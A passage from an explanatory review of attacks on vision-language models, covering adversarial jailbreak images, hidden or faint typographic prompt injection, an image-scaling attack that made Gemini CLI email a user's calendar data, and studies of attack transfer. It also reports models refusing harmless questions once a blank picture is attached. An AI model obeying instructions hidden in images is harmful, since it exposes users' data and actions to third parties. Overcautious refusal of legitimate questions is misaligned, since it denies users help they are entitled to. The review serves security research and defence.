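Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, tested that more directly. Their training set contained no requests and no agreeing openings, only 66 derogatory sentences about one gender, one race and humanity as a whole. They looked for the picture that made these sentences most likely:

x_adv = argmin over x of Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | x)

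where yᵢ is one of the sentences. They then attached the picture to 40 harmful requests, sampled ten answers to each from MiniGPT-4 and judged the answers by hand. The table gives the share of answers that complied.

| Input | Attacks on social groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Altered, ε = 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
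| Altered, ε = 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Altered, ε = 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| Altered, no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Optimised text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The 66 sentences contained insults and hostility to humanity, so the first and last columns are close to what the researchers optimised for. The middle columns are more surprising, because an image optimised on those sentences also made the model more willing to write disinformation and help with crimes. Qi and colleagues compare optimising the image to tuning a soft prompt. They suggest that the sentences serve as examples of a model with no safety training, and that the image makes the model behave that way in general.

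MiniGPT-4's refusals were already weak, since it complied with half of the violence and crime requests when shown an ordinary picture. Qi and colleagues also attacked a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-Chat, which they considered the most thoroughly safety-trained open language model at the time. On 1,225 text prompts known to draw out toxic continuations, the attack raised the share of toxic outputs from 9.2% to 52.3%. The attack was therefore not limited to weakly trained models, though this test measures offensive language rather than compliance with harmful requests.

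### The refusal test on LLaVA-13B

Bailey and colleagues tried the agreeing openings on LLaVA-13B, with harmful requests that they had kept out of training.

| Input | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 4% |
| Altered, ε = 1/255 | 10% |
| Altered, ε = 2/255 | 8% |
| Altered, ε = 4/255 | 76% |
| Altered, ε = 8/255 | 92% |
| Altered, ε = 16/255 | 92% |
| Altered, ε = 32/255 | 90% |
| Altered, no limit | 64% |
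| Optimised text, no picture | 82% |

The success rate falls from 92% with a pixel-change limit of 8/255 to 64% with no limit. Every picture allowed under the limit is also allowed without it, so a picture that scores 92% was still available. Either the optimiser failed to find such a picture, or a worse one scored better on the proxy.

After looking at the failures, Bailey and colleagues suspect that the proxy caused them. They hypothesise that the model learned to reproduce the agreeing sentence exactly, without going on to answer the request. The loss covers only that sentence, so a useful answer after it does not lower the loss. A powerful image can keep lowering the loss by making the sentence more certain, even if this damages the rest of the reply. A small pixel budget would limit the damage.

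They didn't test this hypothesis, for example by optimising for longer answers. Qi and colleagues' figures are loosely consistent with it. Qi and colleagues used no agreeing sentence that a picture could overfit, and the picture with no limit scored highest in two of their four categories. But they used a different model and different requests, so the comparison is weak.

Text does almost as well as images here, although it did much worse than them in the exact-string test. The refusal task is probably easier, because many different answers count as success. The model already has whatever knowledge it will use, so the attack only has to turn a refusal into an agreement.

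The 82% also supports Carlini and colleagues' prediction that better text attacks would break safety training too. Qi and colleagues had likewise warned that better search methods might narrow the gap between text and images. Their own optimised text took about 12 times as much computation as the pictures and reduced compliance with violence and crime requests from 50.1% to 24.0%. A model's refusals can therefore be fragile even without a picture, so an explanation of image jailbreaks has to account for what the picture adds.

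### Candidate explanations

One possibility is that models learned to refuse mainly from text. This was true of MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, whose language model, Vicuna, learned its refusals from text conversations before it was connected to a vision encoder. For newer models, the evidence comes from behaviour. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models and found that refusal depended mostly on the wording of the request. When a harmful photograph came with a neutral question, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% across models.

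This explains why a model might overlook harm that appears only in a picture. But in the attacks by Qi, Bailey and their colleagues, the harmful request is in plain text, which safety training covers best. Thin coverage can explain these jailbreaks only if the model learned to refuse such requests but not to keep refusing when unusual image tokens come with them.

Another explanation is that teaching the model to use images weakened its earlier safety training. Bailey and colleagues suggest this is why LLaVA answered 4% of harmful requests even with an ordinary picture. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark study by Tu and colleagues, which concluded that visual training often weakens a model's original safeguards. Carlini and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this explanation. LLaVA's developers retrained its language model along with the projector, and attacks on it needed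 an average image change of 0.86 (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), compared with 2.5 to 2.7 for MiniGPT-4, whose language model stayed frozen. The two models also differ in other ways, including their encoders, so the retraining may not be the cause.

The attack also worked on MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, whose language model is identical to the original Vicuna when there is no image. Visual training therefore could not have erased any of its refusals. Weakened safety training may make an attack easier, but the attack works without it.

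The remaining explanation is that image tokens can take values that no text produces, because they don't come from the lookup table. If safety training shaped the model's behaviour only around the vectors used in that training, an optimiser could search elsewhere for a way past refusals. The "modality gap" between image vectors and text vectors is consistent with this explanation. But the 82% for text shows that an attack can work using only the vectors of ordinary tokens. The larger space may matter mainly because gradients make it easy to search.

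### What the picture changes inside the model

Researchers can look for traces of these effects in a model's activations, the intermediate vectors it computes. A common method subtracts the average activation for prompts the model refuses from the average for prompts it answers. The difference is a direction in activation space. Shifting the activations along this direction should make the model more likely to comply, and the opposite shift should make it more likely to refuse.

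Images and text seem to act on the same direction. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) reports that refusal directions computed separately from different types of input were highly similar in all three models tested, especially in the last layer. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the change caused by adding an image with the direction from refusal to compliance in text alone, and finds a positive alignment in all 15 cases. Some overlap is expected because both measures compare a state closer to refusal with one closer to compliance. Still, these results make it less likely that images bypass refusals through a separate mechanism.

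Researchers disagree about what the shift means. Zou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* that an image makes the model mistake an unsafe request for a safe one. They found that images, even blank ones, moved activations towards those of safe requests, and that jailbreaks succeeded more often when the shift was larger.

Wei and colleagues think that the model still recognises the danger but fails to act on it. They object that the perception account rests mainly on tests that moved the harmful content from the text into the picture. This also changes the wording, so the picture may not be responsible for the result. They kept the harmful request in the text and studied three open models with up to 19 billion parameters. Harmful requests that the models answered formed a separate cluster from both harmless requests and refused ones.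 Many of the harmful answers also included warnings about danger or illegality, which a model that had mistaken the request for a safe one would be unlikely to write.

To measure the effect of a picture, Wei and colleagues first subtract the activation for the text alone from the activation for the text with the picture:

Δh = h(picture, text) − h(text)

They then compute how far this change points along d, a vector of length one running from the average refused case to the average jailbroken case:

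s = Δh · d

Dividing s by the length of Δh gives a number between −1 and 1, which was typically above 0.3 for jailbreaks and below 0.1 for harmless requests. At 0.3, the direction d accounts for 0.3² = 9% of the squared length of Δh, so most of the change a picture causes is unrelated to refusal.

Part of this separation follows from the method, because the researchers defined d by the difference between refused and jailbroken cases. Their interventions are stronger evidence and show that d affects behaviour. Pushing refused cases along d turned 67.7% to 80.1% of them into jailbreaks, and removing the component along d from jailbroken cases restored many refusals. These results are weaker evidence about whether the model has "recognised" the harm, since a warning can be a learned pattern of phrasing.

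Qi and colleagues optimised an image for insults, but it also made disinformation and help with crimes more likely. A shared direction in the model's activations could also explain this result, if moving along it makes all three more likely. This is a conjecture, because they didn't measure activations.

Wei and colleagues tested one kind of optimised image. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 76.1% of requests paired with these images, and 11.3% once the researchers removed the shift. But it also answered 73.7% to 84.9% of requests from the same benchmark when they came with related, unoptimised pictures. Because the model refused so few requests even with unoptimised pictures, the test can't show how an optimised image overcomes a strong refusal.

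### Refusals in newer models

Adding an image does not weaken refusals in every model. The idea that it does comes largely from older open models. Wei and colleagues report that a blank picture raised the jailbreak rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28 percentage points. Many newer models behave differently, and five of the ten in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* refused more than 90% of direct harmful requests whatever picture came with them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell from 90.7% without a picture to 76.9% with a harmful one, while Qwen3-VL-2B's rose from 85.6% without a picture to between 88% and 99% with one, depending on the picture.

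Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, found the same reversal in commercial models. They attached a blank white picture to two sets of 100 requests, one of harmless questions on sensitive topics and one of harmful requests.

| Model | Harmless questions refused, without → with picture | Harmful requests answered, without → with picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
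| GPT-4o mini | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |

The picture made three of the four models stricter, mostly toward people with legitimate questions. A filter added by the provider can't be the only cause, because the open model Qwen3-VL-8B became about as strict when run on the researchers' own computers. But a blank picture had the opposite effect on Pixtral-12B, another open model, raising the share of harmful requests it answered from 48% to 81%.

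None of these commercial models is its developer's current flagship, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues did not test optimised images. But their results show that refusals can depend on details irrelevant to the request. Changing the blank picture from white to black raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusals of harmless questions by 22 points, and enlarging it raised Qwen3-VL-8B's by 16. A search over individual pixels might therefore find a picture that makes a model more compliant, even if an ordinary picture makes that model stricter.

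## Instructions written inside the image as text

An attacker can also write instructions in the image itself, which researchers call a typographic attack. Vision-language models read text in signs, forms and screenshots, and they sometimes treat it as a request. The attacker needs only a program that can put text on a picture, with no gradients or surrogate model, so the attack is as easy to try on a closed commercial model as on an open one.

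### Reading the text and obeying it

Better models read text more accurately and follow instructions more closely, and both improvements could make this attack easier. In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, Zhu (2025) showed a range of models a photograph of a tiger, with a user prompt asking what the image showed. In one version, text on the photograph told the model to say hello instead of describing the picture. In a harder version, the text told it to act as if the animal were a cat. As a control, Zhu also asked each model what text was on the image.

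Every model could read the text, but most did not follow the instructions in it. PaliGemma (three billion parameters), Qwen-VL (seven billion), MiniGPT (13 billion) and LLaVA models with up to 32 billion followed neither the simpler instruction nor the harder one. LLaVA-72B and Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max followed only the simpler one, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o followed both. Zhu concludes that larger models are more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions.

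The test is only weak evidence for the claim, because it used pictures of one animal and the models differ in much more than size. But it shows that a model can read an instruction in a picture without acting on it.

### Refused requests turned into pictures

Some early work on typographic attacks studied users seeking a jailbreak. A model that learned to refuse typed requests might answer the same words in a picture, and a filter that checks only the typed message would miss them. Gong, Ran and colleagues introduced such an attack in *FigStep* (2023). In *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg cite a success rate of 82.5% for it across six open models. *MM-SafetyBench* (Xin Liu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that pairs harmful requests with related pictures, some of which contain text. The pictures raised the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B by about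 30 percentage points. Balakrishnan and colleagues quote a larger rise from the same benchmark, from 5% to 77%, presumably for one category of requests.

Those results come from older open models. Balakrishnan and colleagues at Cisco found that harmful prompts succeeded less often as pictures than as typed text on two commercial models. They took 1,000 harmful prompts from a public dataset and sent each one both as typed text and as black letters on a white 1024 × 1024 pixel image. They paired each image with a neutral instruction to do what it said. GPT-4o judged the answers and counted any useful harmful information as a success, even if it came with warnings.

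| Model | Typed text | Picture, best font size | Picture, 6-pixel font |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% | 1.2% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 75.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% | 23.9% |

However, each of these prompts already contained a text jailbreak, and 23% of them used token strings tuned with Greedy Coordinate Gradient. A picture of such a string does not give the model the same tokens. GPT-4o answered 76.4% of the prompts with tuned strings when they were sent as text and 4.9% when they were sent as pictures, which accounts for more than half of its overall drop. Qwen3-VL answered them about equally often in either form, so the change of tokens can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o's answer rate also fell, from 71.2% as text to 38.4% as pictures, for prompts written in ordinary language by an automated method called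 TAP.

The study therefore shows that turning a working text jailbreak into a picture can weaken it. It doesn't show whether a picture helps with a plain request that the model would refuse as text. Balakrishnan and colleagues also turned off the guardrails on the commercial models, so their test could not measure whether a picture is better at getting past a filter on typed text.

Their results also complicate Zhu's conclusion about model size. Qwen3-VL-4B is smaller than most of the models that ignored the text in Zhu's test, yet it complied with nearly half of the pictures. However, the user's message told it to follow the image, which Zhu's question did not do. Small models can evidently obey text in a picture when the user directs them to it, but a third-party attacker needs a model that obeys the text without that direction.

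### Text that a person overlooks

A third party wants the model to follow the text without the user noticing it. In a Cisco blog post, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues give the example of an IT assistant that reads employees' screens and encounters instructions in a web page banner or document preview. The instructions might tell it to reveal information or open the attacker's site. In an early demonstration on OpenAI's GPT-4V, text in an image made the model leak the user's conversation.

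An attacker can hide the text by giving it low contrast. Letters only slightly lighter than the sky behind them are hard to see on a screen, but in the pixel values the model receives, the pixels inside the letters all differ from their surroundings in the same direction. Zhu's method finds the part of a photograph where the colour is most even, then shifts every pixel inside the letter shapes by ε.

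Zhu tested this on LLaVA-NeXT-72B with 500 photographs of cats and dogs. The model chose the breed from four options, and the hidden text was an instruction to give a particular wrong answer. Without an attack, the model was right 91.0% of the time, so it would have given the attacker's answer about 3% of the time if its mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options. The table compares the best faint-text results with the best results from optimised pixels.

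| Largest change to a colour value | Faint text | Transferred pixel attack |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37.6% | 7.8% |
| 16/255 | 65.4% | 11.8% |
| 32/255 | 76.6% | 12.6% |

The comparison favours text because Zhu didn't optimise the pixel attacks on the full target model. Calculating gradients through its 72 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so Zhu used a seven-billion-parameter surrogate or the vision encoder that the two models share. With direct access to a smaller LLaVA model's weights, Bailey and colleagues needed a perturbation of only 4/255 to force a fixed sentence most of the time. The table still fairly represents the choice facing an attacker who lacks the compute to run the optimisation on the target.

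Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, measured how much less often an attack works when its text is harder to see. They added text to everyday photographs instructing GPT-4-turbo to output a fixed string instead of a description. The 12 wordings they tried worked between 73% and 100% of the time when the letters were bright purple.

They then hid the letters by giving them colours taken from the background. The best method gave the whole message the average colour of the surrounding region, lightened by 20 brightness steps, and worked 64% of the time. Lightening the colour by 15 steps worked 52% of the time, and leaving it unchanged worked 18% of the time. Matching the colour separately for each letter worked at most 25% of the time, and blending each pixel with the one beneath it at most 10%. Both methods follow the background more closely, but this also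 breaks up the outlines that the model needs to recognise the letters.

The wording also affected the success rate. The 64% came from a message that listed the objects in the photograph, told the model to ignore them, and then gave the main instruction. The main instruction alone, in the same colour and position, worked 41% of the time.

Nagaraja and colleagues got the 64% result by sending the pictures without a user question, so the model had no other request to follow and could more easily obey the hidden instruction. They considered the text hard to see, but did not ask people whether they noticed it.

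People can also miss small text, especially in a crowded screenshot, but the model has to be able to read it. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' test, success rose steeply between 6 and 10 pixels, with no consistent gain at larger sizes. Claude's rate went from 1.2% at 6 pixels to 10.5% at 8 and 21.6% at 10. Differences of a few points mean little, because Qwen3-VL's rate on unaltered 20-pixel text was 48.2% in one part of the study and 43.4% in another.

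Viewing conditions affect how often the attack succeeds when a model sees the text through a camera. Tilting the text by 30 degrees cut the success rate from 18.0% to 8.3% on Claude and from 74.5% to 37.7% on Mistral, but left GPT-4o at about 6%. Heavy blur reduced Claude's rate to 0.7%.

### Text that appears when the system shrinks the image

Resizing usually hinders an attacker who has tuned individual pixels, but *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes an attack that depends on it. The attacker makes a large picture that looks harmless but reveals hidden instructions when the system shrinks it for the model.

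Shrinking a picture means computing each new pixel from several old ones. The simplest method, nearest neighbour, keeps one of the old pixels and discards the others. If it reduces the width and height to a quarter each, it keeps one pixel in 16. An attacker who knows which pixels it keeps can write the message in those alone, and a person looking at the original mostly sees the pixels that will be discarded.

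Another common method, bicubic interpolation, computes each new pixel y as a weighted sum of 16 neighbouring pixels:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆

The weights are fixed, and some are much larger than others. Changing the pixels with large weights affects y most while altering the original least. Trail of Bits' software calculates these changes and applies them to a dark area of a picture. When the system shrinks the picture, that area's background turns red while the letters stay black, so the message stands out.

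The attacker has to know which method the system uses and which software library implements it, because libraries implement the same method differently. Trail of Bits identified both from outside the system by sending test pictures, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, that each implementation distorts in its own way.

The firm reports successful attacks on Google's Gemini command-line tool (Gemini CLI), Gemini's web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI assistant from another company. Vertex AI Studio showed users the full-size picture, so they never saw the version the model received.

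The post describes one data theft in detail. A user gave Gemini CLI an ordinary-looking picture, and the hidden text made the assistant email the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker through Zapier, a service that connects applications. The theft also depended on Zapier's default configuration, which the researchers had used and which let the assistant use Zapier's tools without asking the user for confirmation. For the other products, the post describes no stolen data and gives no success rates. Neither the post nor SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* includes a response from Google, Zapier or Genspark.

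Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. If a system must shrink an image, the firm recommends showing the user the result. It considers it more important to require the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

### Faint text reinforced with optimised pixels

Attackers can also combine text with pixel optimisation. Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* that a faint message alone had little effect on the model's answer unless someone asked about text in the picture. They therefore added optimised pixel changes, keeping the total change within 16/255.

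The researchers had no access to the commercial models' weights, so they optimised the picture on open vision encoders. The optimiser moved the picture's vectors towards those of the target sentence and those of a second picture, which showed the sentence as white letters on black. Because this second target consists of image vectors, it avoids the modality gap that probably prevented Bagdasaryan's group from matching an image directly to a text. In a captioning test on GPT-4o, removing the second target cut the success rate from 74% to 22%. Removing the faint message cut it only to 54%, so most of the success came from the optimised pixels.

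| Model | Captioning | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81% | 79% |
| Claude 4.5 | 7% | 2% |

Each figure comes from 100 pictures. The captioning figures overstate the attacker's control. Ding and colleagues say that success requires the exact target sentence, but they counted any answer whose similarity to the target a language model rated above 0.3. GPT-4o's captions averaged only 0.339. Its answers to the science questions averaged 0.820, but the target there was a short wrong answer such as "None of the above".

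GPT-5 resisted the attack better than GPT-4o, and Claude 4.5 almost always resisted it, so more capable models are not always easier to attack. The developers of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 may have trained them to ignore text in images, or the models' encoders may differ more from the open encoders that Ding and colleagues used to build the attack. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

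The Cisco group also combined text with optimisation, but started with text that was hard for the model to read. In their first paper, they compared the vector for each prompt with the vector for its picture, using separate models that place text and images in a shared space. Across the twelve font sizes, attacks succeeded more often when the two vectors were closer, with correlations between distance and success of −0.71 to −0.93.

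This distance seems to measure how legible the text is, and is a poor predictor of whether the model will refuse. The TAP prompts were further from their pictures than the Greedy Coordinate Gradient prompts were, but as pictures they worked on GPT-4o far more often than the Greedy Coordinate Gradient prompts did (38.4% against 4.9%).

Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, tested whether reducing the distance would make failed attacks succeed. They took pictures of tiny, blurred or rotated text and looked for the pixel change δ that maximises

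(1/4) Σₖ cos( Imageₖ(I + δ), Textₖ(p) )

where I is the picture, p is the prompt written in it, and k runs over four open models that turn images and text into vectors. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. No pixel value could change by more than 32/255.

The largest increases in success rate were from 0% to 28% (14 of 50 pictures) on Claude with heavily blurred text, and from 0% to 16% (8 of 50) on GPT-4o with text rotated by 90 degrees. The starting rates were 0% by design because the researchers had selected prompts that worked on both models as typed text but failed on both as degraded pictures. Some of the pictures might have succeeded on a second try without changes.

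In several cases the change mainly made the text readable. GPT-4o failed to read 35 of the 50 pictures with 6-pixel text before the change and 10 after it, but its refusals rose from 10 to 28 and only one attack succeeded. With rotated text, Claude's refusals fell from 27 to 19. Balakrishnan and Mendapara interpret this as a weakening of the model's safety training, but better reading could also explain it. All the selected prompts were jailbreaks that worked on Claude when typed, so reading more of the wording might be enough to make it answer instead of refusing.

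### Access, visibility and text recognition

Written instructions and optimised pixels leave different traces and require different kinds of access.

| Method | Access needed | What a person sees | What text recognition could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | None beyond getting the picture to the model | Readable words | The words |
| Faint or small text | The same, though trying it on the target helps | Words that are easy to miss | The words, if the program is sensitive enough |
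| Text revealed by shrinking | Knowledge of the resizing method | An apparently harmless picture | Little in the original; the words in the small version |
| Text with pixels optimised on open encoders | Weights of the open encoders | Slight noise, possibly with traces of letters | Uncertain |
| Optimised pixels alone | Weights of the target, or of a surrogate from which the attack transfers | Slight noise, or nothing at small budgets | Usually nothing |

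Text is easier to use for an attacker who knows little about the target, but a defender can look for it. A program that reads text could search each picture before the model receives it, though it would have to search the resized version to catch the kind of message that Trail of Bits hid. Low contrast does not fully protect the attacker either, since Ding and colleagues observed that models responded to the faint message when asked about text in the picture.

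Balakrishnan and Mendapara write in the second paper that they did not test their images against defences based on detection. Cisco's blog post about the paper, *Reading Between the Pixels*, nevertheless states that an attacker can make images that register as illegible noise in a text-recognition filter but that the model can still read. Underhill (2026), in *Cisco Reveals Security Gaps in Vision Language Models*, reports this as something the researchers demonstrated. The claim is plausible for heavily blurred text, but a person would still see a picture of blurred text, and a change of 32/255 is large enough to notice.

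Images made only of optimised pixels usually contain no words, but text recognition might still catch a few of these images, such as the squares with readable fragments in Bailey and colleagues' experiments.

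## How reliably attack images work, and on which models

Most of the high success rates reported so far for optimised images come from attacks on the model used to build the image. Attackers usually have to rely on transfer against closed commercial models, where published success rates range from 0% to over 80%. These rates come from different attacks and use different definitions of success.

### What counts as success

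An attack can change a model's answer without inserting what the attacker wanted. For example, an attack meant to insert a web address might only make the model describe a photograph of a dog as a collage of text. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) measured these two effects separately on the same answers.

They chose seven target phrases, including an invitation to visit a website and a request for the user's card number, and seven ordinary pictures. First they optimised an image on two, three or four open models at once, so that the models would write the phrase in reply to any of 60 harmless questions. Because the resulting image looks nothing like a real photograph, they passed it through AnyAttack, a published neural network that turns one image into faint noise that can be added to another. They added this noise to the ordinary pictures with ε = 16/255, then asked the same models 15 questions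 about each picture, with and without the noise, which gave 6,615 pairs of answers.

| Effect on the answer | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Wording changed noticeably | 66.4% |
| Content changed substantially or completely | 46.6% |
| Any trace of the target phrase | 0.756% (50 pairs) |
| The phrase or a close variant | 0.287% (19 pairs) |
| The phrase itself, verbatim or nearly so | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

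A program compared the wording, and a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged the rest. A "trace" could be as slight as the word "PRESIDENT" in a description of a cat photograph when the target phrase was about a stolen election.

The 66.4% is an average over models that behaved very differently. BLIP-2 accounts for a third of the pairs, and the program detected no change in any of its answers. On the other three models, the wording changed in 98.6% to 100% of pairs. Liu and Lao suspect either that BLIP-2 filters out the noise, because a component called the Q-Former compresses each picture into 32 tokens, or that AnyAttack loses the part of the signal that would affect BLIP-2. They did not show BLIP-2 the first-stage image directly, which could separate these explanations. The Q-Former can't be a complete defence, because the slanted-answer images described earlier worked on InstructBLIP,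 which also has one, though they used twice the perturbation budget. Finding no changes in 2,205 pairs is also odd enough that it would be worth checking the test software for a fault.

Liu and Lao conclude that the target text appears in answers mainly for screenshots and documents, where an answer could naturally include a web address or an account number. Their counts support this only for verbatim copies of the target, both of which came from a screenshot of program code when the question asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B to extract all the text. Traces of the target appeared at about the same rate, 0.75%, for the four screenshots and documents (29 of 3,780 pairs) and the three photographs (21 of 2,835).

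The paper reports that the judge's ratings agreed well with those of a "human labeller", but the labeller was another model, Claude Opus 4.7. Cohen's kappa for the target phrase was 0.77 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), which shows that the two models rated the answers similarly. A person might have rated the borderline cases differently, but is unlikely to have done so when an answer repeated the phrase verbatim.

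A more serious limit is that AnyAttack partly erases the target phrase. For example, "card number" came out as "account number", and the attacker's email address came out as a different address. The figures therefore don't measure direct white-box attacks, which skip this intermediate step. Bailey and colleagues got an exact sentence 99% of the time with direct attacks. The figures do show that a single success rate can be very misleading, because counting every changed answer would have given about 90 times the rate found by counting only answers with the target.

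Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) point out a similar problem with jailbreak studies in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Niu and colleagues had earlier reported jailbreak images that transferred between open models. They counted as a success any answer that did not begin with one of a fixed set of refusal phrases, so nonsense could count, and they did not report how often the models complied without an attack. Schaeffer and colleagues sent one of Niu and colleagues' examples, a request for a fake news article, to the same target model with no image, and the model wrote nearly the same article. They also saw success rates move by about 10 percentage points from random sampling alone, while many of the differences that Niu and colleagues reported were about 5 points.

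### Transfer between open models

Bailey and colleagues optimised an image hijack on two models at once to test whether it would transfer to a third. It worked 99.8% of the time on one of the two and 80.6% on the other, but never on the third model, which they had not used in the optimisation.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried the same thing with jailbreaks on a much larger scale, using more than 40 open models. Most came from Prismatic, a family of models that combine different vision encoders and language models but share the same training code, so researchers can vary one part at a time. The team added 18 models of their own, built on newer language models such as Llama 3.

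The researchers optimised each image for 50,000 steps and let every pixel take any value. The targets were useful answers to harmful requests, drawn from three datasets, one containing 48,000 training examples. Claude 3 Opus then rated the models' answers to new requests for harmfulness and usefulness on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to percentages. They compared each optimised image with its unoptimised starting point, so that a model that complies anyway would not count as jailbroken.

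Every image jailbroke the model it was optimized against within about 500 steps. The images had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared a vision encoder or language model with the original. Safety training in the language model made no difference either.

Schaeffer and colleagues optimised images on three different groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. The researchers had attacked several models together because earlier work on image classifiers and text attacks found that this improves transfer.

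They then looked for pairs of models similar enough for transfer to work. Four models had started from identical weights and trained on overlapping data. An image built on one of them raised the average score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it came from. Further training weakened transfer. An image built on a model after one pass through its training data scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, when the score without an attack was about 30%.

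A small difference in training stopped transfer entirely. Some developers train the projector alone before training it together with the language model, while others train both together from the start. An image built on a one-stage model had no effect on its two-stage counterpart, although both started from the same weights. The extra stage leaves the language model unchanged, so it mainly gives the projector a different starting point for the rest of training. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that transfer depends heavily on how the image vectors enter the language model.

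Images optimised on eight close relatives of the target did transfer strongly, with scores near the maximum for every target except the two-stage model. If a company has lightly retrained a public model, an attacker might be able to exploit this by making several retrained versions of that public model and optimising an image on them, but the experiment did not test this.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that jailbreaking eight models at once took about as many steps as jailbreaking one, which may help explain why attacking eight unrelated models doesn't help. The search should have been harder if the optimiser had needed to find a weakness common to all eight. They suggest that an image has so many possible forms that it can hold a separate solution for each model. A text attack of 20 tokens has around 10¹⁰⁰ possible forms, while a 512 × 512 image has 256 to the power of 786,432, a number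 with almost 1.9 million digits.

Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether transferable jailbreak images exist. They used a basic form of optimisation and say they lacked the computing power to try more elaborate ones.

### Data space and representation space

Text jailbreaks often transfer between language models, and altered pictures often transfer between image classifiers. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for why jailbreak images fail to transfer. An attack in data space changes the input that all models receive in the same form, such as the words of a prompt. An attack in representation space changes the vectors inside a particular model. The paper argues that data-space attacks can transfer, while representation-space attacks do not unless the models arrange their vectors in similar ways.

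Suppose a network describes each input with two numbers and outputs the first. A second network stores the same numbers in the opposite order and outputs the second. The two networks give identical outputs for every input, so an input that fools one also fools the other. But if an attacker adds 5 to the first number inside each network, the first network's output rises by 5 and the second network's output stays the same.

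Gupta and colleagues prove a general version. Let a network's output be

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is its internal vector for the input x, and w holds the weights that turn this vector into an output. A second network computes the same outputs from vectors that an invertible matrix Q has rearranged, with φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw. Any change to x affects both networks equally. If the attacker instead adds δ to the internal vector, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ), which is usually a different number.

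When Q is a random rotation and δ is the best attack on the first network, the effect on the second network averages zero. Its typical size, as a fraction of the effect on the first, is about

√(2 / πH)

where H is the length of the vector. For H = 4,096, a common length in models with seven billion parameters, this comes to about 1.2%, and half the time the effect is in the wrong direction. Real models differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, so the proof illustrates the idea without predicting any actual transfer rate.

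Their next test used ten small image classifiers that differed only in their random training seed. Changes to the pixels worked almost as well on new classifiers as on the ones they were made to attack, but changes to the vectors inside a classifier mostly failed on the others. The vector changes transferred best at the first layer, where the classifiers had perhaps diverged least.

For language models, the researchers optimised a soft prompt of 80 vectors. It often jailbroke the model it was optimised on but had almost no effect on independently developed models with vectors of the same length. It transferred among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model that differed only in their later fine-tuning. The average cosine similarity between internal vectors was above 0.9 for pairs of these versions and below 0.05 for independent models. This is good evidence for the exception in the theory, although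 the attack's success varied a lot between runs.

The fourth test concerned vision-language models, where the argument is less direct because an image is an ordinary input and every model can receive the same file. Gupta and colleagues still class image attacks with representation-space attacks. They reason that text is the real data for a language model, while an image works more like a change to the model's internal vectors, because each model's encoder and projector convert the image differently.

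To test this, they optimised text on pairs of Prismatic models and tried it on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100% across targets, and those with the same language model as the attacked pair tended to be more vulnerable. The models received no images, so the experiment confirms that text jailbreaks can transfer where Schaeffer and colleagues' images did not, but it doesn't show that images behave like internal vectors.

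Gupta and colleagues optimised the vectors that the projector passes to the language model, bypassing the picture and the encoder, and these attacks did transfer. They also found that no two models had similar image vectors just after the projector, while models with the same language model had very similar ones by its last layer. Both findings suggest that the projector blocks transfer, which agrees with the result for two-stage training. However, an attacker who can only upload a picture can't set the projector's output vectors directly.

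### A jailbreak image that does transfer

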